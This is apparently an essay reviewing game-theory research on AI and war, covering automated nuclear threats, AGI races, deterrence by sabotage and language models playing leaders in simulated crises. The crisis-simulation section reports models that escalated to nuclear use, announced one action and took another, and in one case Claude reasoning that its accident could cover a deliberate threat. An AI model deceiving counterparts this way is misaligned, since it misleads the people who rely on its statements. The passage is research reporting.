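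Even a credible automated threat may not be worth the risk of an accident. Suppose A would normally get 0.58 of the prize, the middle of the bargaining range, but can get 0.68 with an automated threat. If an accidental nuclear war would give A a payoff of −10, automation benefits A only if the risk of an accident is below about 0.9 per cent. The extra 0.10 comes from B, so any risk of an accident leaves the two states worse off in total.

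The danger is greater if both states automate. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, each state can try to bind itself to a demand, and war follows if both succeed. If both try and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of war is 25 per cent. If automation raised each state's chance of success to 90 per cent and both still tried, the chance of war would be 81 per cent.

According to AI Frontiers, governments are very unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because leaders do not want to give up such an important decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have this authority. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, although the published requests might not include secret projects.

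Governments may delegate less dramatic decisions more readily. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that autonomous vehicles could clash at sea or in the air, or automated responses to cyber attacks could escalate, without any leader deciding to start a war. A system that the rival doesn't know about adds a risk of accident without deterring anyone. Erskine and Miller also worry about systems that only give advice, because people tend to defer to computers. The analyst Scott Bade told GZERO Media that Israeli operators in Gaza had accepted targeting recommendations "pretty uncritically".

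Automation could also make proxy wars harder to contain. Kempkey and colleagues argue that during the Cold War, great powers had time to restrain the forces they supported and could deny responsibility for what those forces did. They expect autonomous systems and faster decisions to make both restraint and denial harder, but they do not measure the size of this effect.

### Signalling with uncrewed forces

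Uncrewed ships and aircraft let a state threaten a rival without risking its own people. The Belfer Center argues that this makes threats more credible, because the state can carry them out cheaply and without a large mobilisation, but also creates new opportunities for unintended escalation.

The argument about credibility works best for small threats. Suppose A wants a concession worth 0.05. A's losses would average 0.08 if it sent crewed ships to get the concession and 0.02 if it sent uncrewed ones. B can dismiss a threat to send crewed ships, since A's losses would exceed the value of the concession, but has reason to believe a threat to send uncrewed ones.

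A deployment that risks less is a weaker signal of resolve in a larger dispute. Sending crewed ships shows B that A is willing to risk 0.08, while sending uncrewed ones shows only that A is willing to risk 0.02, which a bluffing state might also do. A may therefore have to put soldiers in danger to convince B that it would fight a major war, even if machines would be more useful militarily. This follows from the theory of costly signals, but only evidence from real crises or experiments could show whether governments interpret uncrewed forces this way.

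### How large the effect could be

AI Frontiers argues that AI is making war more likely by intensifying arms races, causing miscalculation and shortening the time for decisions. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects an international crisis or worse unless governments change course. He argues that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, for example by allowing less time for outside testing, and that the consequences will worsen as armed forces adopt AI at scale. His evidence on testing comes from companies, but armed forces may behave differently because they suffer directly when their weapons fail.

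Military spending on AI is only weak evidence of an unusually intense arms race. The Belfer Center cites estimates that it doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Even the 2028 figure would be less than 3 per cent of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2016. The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as AI. The figure Scharre used for the United States alone in 2020 was $5 billion, which is more than the worldwide estimate for 2022.

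Fearon expects AI to do little to make conquest possible between nuclear powers. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much stronger states. If those states' existing advantages do not make an invasion safe, he sees no reason to think AI would. In the model, nuclear war leaves v close to zero, and replacing soldiers with machines hardly changes that. Fearon is more worried that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons.

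Sarah Kreps thinks that advanced AI could make peace more stable by helping governments predict how their rivals will react. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before such systems arrive, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that rapid progress may therefore be safer than slow progress. Her argument assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, for instance from published test results and the use of computing power. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, so the states with the most to hide may refuse to provide this information.

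Fearon's argument does not apply to wars against states without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States attacked it using Maven. AI may therefore affect the risk of war most where nuclear retaliation is unlikely and leaders already expect to lose little by fighting.

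## The race for advanced AI and the incentive to attack a rival's programme

AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work could bring a larger change than the military systems described so far. Writers call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if it far exceeds human ability, superintelligence. A state that built it first might pull ahead in every other technology, including weapons. Rivals would have reason to fear that the state might use the AI against them or lose control of it.

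In an ordinary arms race, each ship or missile adds a little to its owner's strength, and the main danger is war. But an almost finished atomic bomb has little value, as Stafford and Trager observe in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), so nearly all the reward goes to whoever finishes. An accident can also harm everyone, including the winner. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but physicists still worried about it until they tested the first bomb in 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb.

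### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the earliest well-known model of such a race. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

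Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3, so it wins but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, because losing would be less bad for the laggard.

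The table shows the probability of disaster in four cases, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Capability is equally likely to take any value in the range shown. A wider range means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Case | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capability 0 to 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
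| Two teams, capability 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, capability 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, capability 0 to 1, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

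In this model, a close race is the most dangerous kind, but Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer if the rivals are very hostile. States in their model can wait until they understand the technology better. A state level with its rival has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners on safety, while a capable state that is behind may see cutting corners as its only chance.

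They also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk. Suppose a cautious version of a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a more powerful version has a 40 per cent chance, which every state considers too high. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 20 per cent, states may begin to use it, and the actual risk rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Research that cut the powerful version's risk to 3 per cent would make everyone safer. Safety research is more likely to help when states are very hostile to each other, because they are then more willing to use the powerful version anyway.

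### When knowing more about a rival helps

The first column of the table, which suggests that ignorance is safest, describes teams that don't know even their own capability. For real governments, it is more useful to compare keeping capabilities secret with making them public. Armstrong and colleagues' answer to that comparison depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, so a state with a lower score can win by luck.

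The decisiveness of a race is how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, and 88 per cent of the time at 20. If information is public, two states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. When a race is highly decisive and enmity is high, the second effect is stronger and secrecy is safer. Openness is safer in less decisive races. In the main illustration, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

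Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a similar example from the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which everyone could see, also made the United States speed up, because the United States was only four months behind. These cases show governments reacting to what they believed about a rival, though they are better evidence that governments hurried than that safety suffered.

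Whether AI rivals should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth, which is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest estimating this value from how confident researchers are about the remaining steps. By that test, keeping capabilities secret would become safer as the rivals neared their goal, but that is also when each would most want to know how close the other was.

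### A pact between the leader and the laggard

Stafford and Trager ask whether the state leading the race could persuade the one behind to stop. In their model, two states accumulate knowledge through research, which is costly and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, one of them reaches a breakthrough that benefits it in every later period and harms the other.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

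Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the laggard to stop its research. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. If the leader paid over time, it would have no reason to continue once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take it and resume its research.

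However, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader no longer finds sharing worthwhile. Raising the stakes can make the pact possible at larger gaps, because the leader then has more to lose if the laggard catches up. But if ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough by themselves, both states will race whatever the gap.

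Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to build the bomb. About 40 countries could build one and only nine have, although Stafford and Trager accept that alliances also contributed to this restraint. An AI pact would demand more, because it would require a great power to let its main rival win, whereas most states that gave up nuclear weapons were not competing with the superpowers for supremacy. The pact would also leave the leader free to continue, so it would remove the pressure to hurry but not the risk that the leader loses control of its AI.

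### Does a greater danger slow the race?

One might expect that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Let the prize be the advantage that a working AGI brings to the first state to deploy it, worth 1. Suppose deployment costs 0.1 and has a 0.8 chance of going safely. Otherwise, there is a disaster that costs each state D. A state that deploys first can expect

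0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2D,

and a state that lets its rival deploy first can expect −0.2D. The difference is 0.7, however large D is. Since the disaster would hit both states, its cost cancels out of the comparison.

If D is 10, deploying first is worth −1.3 and deploying second is worth −2. Each state therefore hurries to deploy, although both would prefer that neither did, which would be worth 0. Tan calls the conditions that cause this the "suicide region", which in the example covers every D above 3.5.

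A greater danger can speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The advantage of going first is then 0.7 + 0.1D, or 1.7 when D is 10. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He also concludes that a limited accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise each side's estimate of D.

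These results depend on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same level of risk. In his discussion of nuclear deterrence, he instead assumes that a state that waits survives, so the cost of disaster does discourage a first strike. The table applies that assumption to the AI example, with D set to 10. If both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

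| Payoff to a state | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −2.00 |
| **State deploys** | −1.30 | −1.65 |

This is a stag hunt. Waiting is better if the state thinks the probability that its rival will wait is above 0.21. If D is 20, the threshold falls to 0.10, so a greater danger does encourage restraint when the rival might also hold back. Tan argues in his defence that he is studying a race already under way, in which the rival is accelerating. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

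Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make a state deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the state deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster for private decisions to match the common interest, and Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin. The second is to share the prize. If the state that came second were sure of half, neither would gain by going first. But the winner would have to keep that promise when it had nothing left to fear. The pact described above avoids this problem because the leader shares while the laggard can still threaten to race.

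*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and pausing makes a state less likely to win. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing has none. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by C. In the baseline, losing without a disaster is worth 0.

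The table shows how large C must be for two evenly matched states to pause, according to Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| Case | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The outcome of the race is less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the baseline, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt. But if C is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

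When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. Suppose instead that a pause means stopping, and that a world in which neither state has superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each. A state will then keep to a mutual pause if 0.5 exceeds the 0.85 − 0.15C it could expect from racing alone, which requires C to be above about 2.3. But if its rival races, the risk of disaster is 15 per cent whether or not the state stops. C therefore cancels out, as D does in Tan's model, and the state races however large C is.

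Tan and Roussel and colleagues reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that no state can lower the risk by holding back, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival may hold back and that a careful state can still win and make the outcome safe. Roussel and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible if rivals can see each other stop and neither can break out quickly. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from the goal, but to cause a sprint once one is close.

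Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, polls showing public worry, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers loss of control damaging enough to pause. A government can test AI models at a safety institute and still race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

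### The case for racing

Supporters of racing usually base their case on what they expect the rival to do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that if the United States alone paused, China would gain an enormous advantage. According to Tan, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes a similar case against rigorous safety testing, on the grounds that it would slow development and could lose America its lead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

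Both models support the claim that a state may lose by pausing alone, but they do not show that racing is best if its rival would pause too. The case for racing also assumes that the winner will control the result. If the winner is likely to lose control of its AI system, coming first protects it from its rival but not from the disaster that could follow.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further and argues that the race to superintelligence is self-defeating. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, racing maximises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. Katzke and Futerman see the problem as one of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A state races because superintelligence would let it dominate other states, but the more complete that dominance would be, the more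 reason those states have to attack before the superintelligence is ready.

This argument is weaker if rivals cannot detect the programme or are afraid to attack it. It also matters less if superintelligence brings only a modest advantage, but then there is less reason to race. Advocates of racing who tell the public that the winner will rule the world cannot expect rivals to let the race finish without interfering.

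### When a rival would rather attack

Delaney traces the danger of war to a commitment problem. Other states might gladly accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. But a state with a decisive advantage (one that no other country could resist) could break any promise. Delaney thinks the first state to build superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain such an advantage. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because it would still be very hard to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

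This disagreement can determine whether the condition for preventive war is met. Suppose A and B are equally strong, v is 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and B will finish its system next year. If the system gives B complete dominance, A's chance of winning a later war falls from 0.5 to zero. Otherwise, it stays at 0.5. A attacks now if it thinks the chance of dominance is above about 17 per cent, so it would attack on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's.

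A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than a fifth of the prize. If v were below 0.2, A would not start one even if it were certain that B would dominate it. A would lose much less by sabotaging a programme than by going to war to stop it, so it might well choose sabotage where it would not choose war.

The option of sabotage also changes the incentives in Tan's race. With D at 10, deploying first was worth −1.3 to a state and letting its rival deploy was worth −2. If the state lost only 0.1 by stopping its rival and then did not deploy either, its payoff would be −0.1. The advantage of stopping the rival grows with D, so the size of the disaster matters again, because a larger one gives a state more reason to attack.

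### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such threats can keep the peace. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has little reason to try. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position and need only recognise it, without long treaty negotiations.

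Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyber attacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The idea resembles Debs and Monteiro's result that a visible weapons programme is not worth starting if a rival would destroy it, so it depends on similar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to maintain those conditions.

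States must first be able to identify dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney agrees that well-placed spies would learn a great deal. But he points out that satellites can show a data centre's size, not what is running in it. He also expects secrecy to grow as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

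A rival would also have little time to act if AI began to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which this compresses a decade of progress into a year. If an intelligence service then needed three months to confirm its findings, the programme would meanwhile make what was previously two and a half years of progress. The rival could not deter the programme if even conclusive evidence arrived too late to act on.

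Disabling a project is probably easier than protecting it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still reach it through its staff or its software. However, a damaged project can recover, because its scientists keep their knowledge and may have copies of their work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran still had centrifuge plants in 2015, when a deal placed them under monitoring.

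A state that sabotages a rival's AI programme may only need to delay it, because slowing a shift in power can remove the motive for a preventive war. But the state would have to keep repeating the sabotage as the rival found and repaired each weakness.

Covert sabotage fits poorly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs often fail unpredictably, which hides the attack. But they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. If a state cannot distinguish sabotage from a software fault, a successful attack will not deter it from continuing. It may also mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate against its rival. A state also cannot easily prove that it can carry out its threat, since a cyber weapon may stop working once demonstrated.

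A state making the threat must also specify what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an AI system improves gradually, and the data centre that runs it can also serve ordinary customers. Another of Delaney's readers expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing too slowly to cause alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

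Gradual progress makes it hard for A to carry out a threat to sabotage B's AI programme. Suppose the programme would eventually lower A's payoff by 0.3, in ten steps of 0.03 each, and sabotage would lower it by 0.1. After seven steps, A would lose only another 0.09 by letting B continue, which is less than it would lose by attacking. A therefore has to attack earlier, in response to a step that does little harm in itself, and B may doubt that it will.

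Inspections would make it easier to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them, and that an AI inspector might one day report only whether a project complied, without revealing its secrets. They call the AI inspector speculative, and it would require much more cooperation than they imply when they claim that the standoff needs no negotiated treaty.

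Finally, sabotage must not lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities. They also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless governments and extremists, because deterrence depends on rational opponents. In the last example, A gains 0.2 by stopping B's programme. If a nuclear war would reduce A's payoff by 10, sabotage is worthwhile only if it has less than a 2 per cent chance of starting one. A physical attack on a nuclear power's most valuable research site could easily exceed that risk, so the threats at the top of the escalation ladder are the least believable.

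Attacking first may also bring an advantage. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can escape retaliation, so neither gains by striking. But a state that disabled its rival's AI project could continue its own, and the rival might lose some of the AI it needed to retaliate with a cyber attack. Each side might then want to attack before the other did, or before the other moved its computers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an understanding that neither side will fortify its computers in this way, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. That treaty took years to negotiate, between governments that could count each other's missile sites.

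The nuclear record gives only limited support to the idea that states will attack a rival's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Governments that thought about preventive action knew the programmes existed but decided to live with the result. They might decide differently about superintelligence if they believed a rival's system would leave them defenceless, but a state that doubted it would be attacked would have reason to keep building.

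## Simulated crises played by AI models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts options can still influence what those people decide, and the US armed forces have already used one to recommend targets in Iran. Researchers have therefore begun to have language models play national leaders in simulated crises to learn what advice such systems might give. Some also use the simulations to test theories of war, because they can run a crisis hundreds of times and change a single rule, which is impossible with a historical crisis such as that of July 1914.

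Much of this work starts from an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. The players could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common.

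Game theory makes no clear prediction for a game this open. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) kept the basic design but used realistic conflict regions and measured other behaviour as well as escalation. Other researchers reduced the crisis to a game with known payoffs, let players announce one thing and do another, or asked the same question many times.

### A security dilemma with one rule changed

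*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses the simplest game. In each period, two copies of the same model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Any attack ends the game. Otherwise it stops after ten periods, though the models are told that the number of periods is unknown.

Three other versions each change one rule. One adds a third player, one tells the players the game will last exactly ten periods, and one lets them send non-binding public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played all four versions 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

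| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known end | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Each change moved the share of wars in the direction that theory suggests, but the detailed results support the theory less well than the totals do. Adding a third player makes war more likely because one more player might attack. That alone would have raised the share of wars to about 71 per cent if each model had remained as likely to attack as before. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player version but fought in 30 per cent of its three-player games.

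Several models wrote out the usual backward argument before attacking. Both players will attack in the last period because there is no future to protect, so they have nothing to lose by attacking in the period before, and so on back to the first. This argument assumes that play continues after an attack, but here an attack ends the game. Suppose players collect the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier in every period. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent in period nine gets 5. If both wait, each gets 4 in period nine and 2 in period ten, when both attack, for a total of 6. Peace could therefore last for nine periods, but it did so in only one of the 80 games. The prompt does not say whether players collect payoffs in peaceful periods, so the models' argument may have been correct, though they may also have reproduced the textbook answer to a slightly different problem.

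Allowing messages seems to have made war less common, which is possible in theory because both restraint and attack can be equilibria when players don't know when the game will end. However, almost every war began in the first period, before players could read each other's messages. First-period wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them. After a peaceful first period, war broke out in one of 29 games without messages and one of 47 with them. The prospect of talking, or the new wording of the prompt, must therefore have produced nearly all of the reduction.

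The effect also depended on the model. The messages version cut the share of wars by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet had no wars to prevent. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose slightly, from 25 to 27. So messages did little to protect a player whose opponent was going to attack anyway.

### Nuclear crises with announcements and deadlines

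*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move and announced its own. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players chose simultaneously, and neither had to do what it had announced.

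In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

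Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's announcements were less reliable when the stakes were higher. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Players could announce anything without penalty, so in theory an opponent should give announcements little weight when interests conflict. Claude's opponents could see the record of earlier turns, but Payne found that they did not adjust to this pattern.

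Accidents created the kind of one-sided uncertainty that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, because only the player that suffered one knew it was unintended. Some players exploited this uncertainty. In one case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its own accident could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This fits the theory that a known end weakens restraint, since a player who is losing on the last turn does not have to consider how escalation would affect later turns. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to a regime's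 survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. Each side could gain only what the other lost, and no game could end in an agreed settlement. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the models would have found a deal that both sides preferred to war, which is the central question in the bargaining model.

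*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios in which real states play the leading role. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. A long game offers more opportunities to use a weapon than a single question does, and Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Neither figure can therefore serve as a general estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike.

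### Arming dilemmas told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 wrote each scenario to fit a particular game, and two copies of the model being tested then played it once, without communicating. In one scenario, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

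Across all the games, the models made the choice that was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 77 per cent in chicken. In theory, cooperation is much easier to justify in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but some models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and only 31 per cent of stag hunts.

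Whether a model behaves as game theory predicts depends partly on whether the prompt looks like a game theory problem. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken reduced the share of socially best choices by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

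Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios by describing them in the prompt. Without them, the six models in this part of the study made the socially best choice 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 points, to 93 per cent, while contracts raised it by 3 points. The mediator helped much more than one would expect from game theory, because a recommendation can help players coordinate in a stag hunt but does not remove the incentive to arm in a prisoner's dilemma. Prisoner's dilemmas make up almost a third of the scenarios, so the models must have cooperated in at least about three-quarters of them to reach 93 per cent. They may have accepted the mediator's recommendations because developers train language models to follow instructions, a reason that would not apply to a government.

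The results for chicken are closer to theory. Without any institution, both sides chose the disastrous action in 6 per cent of cases. This rose to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that had read in the prompt that the other side would give way often went straight ahead, which is the best reply in chicken.

### What makes a model recommend an invasion

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. The study used five stories about military intervention and varied seven facts in each, giving 640 versions. The model answered each version 100 times, and its average score was 35. High public support for war at home raised the score by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9, heavy military losses by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian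 deaths by 6.

The costs of war had the effect that theory predicts, although each cost had much less influence than public support. A closing window of opportunity raised the score by only 1 point, whereas the theory of preventive war treats it as an important reason to attack. But the prompt did not say what would happen after the window closed, so the model had little information for judging how much the window mattered.

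Repeating one of the stories with four other models gave average scores from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closing window raised the score by 19 points, but a high chance of victory lowered it by 8, which is hard to reconcile with any theory of war. In every game about a rising and a declining state, the models in Payne's simulation argued for acting before the balance of power changed, but some of the instructions told them that the opportunity might not come again.

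### From simulated crises to real ones

A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question in their crisis scenarios to models five times, varying the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who asks only once would not see this variation.

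How often the models chose a nuclear threat or strike also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect real policies, since some states threaten early nuclear use.

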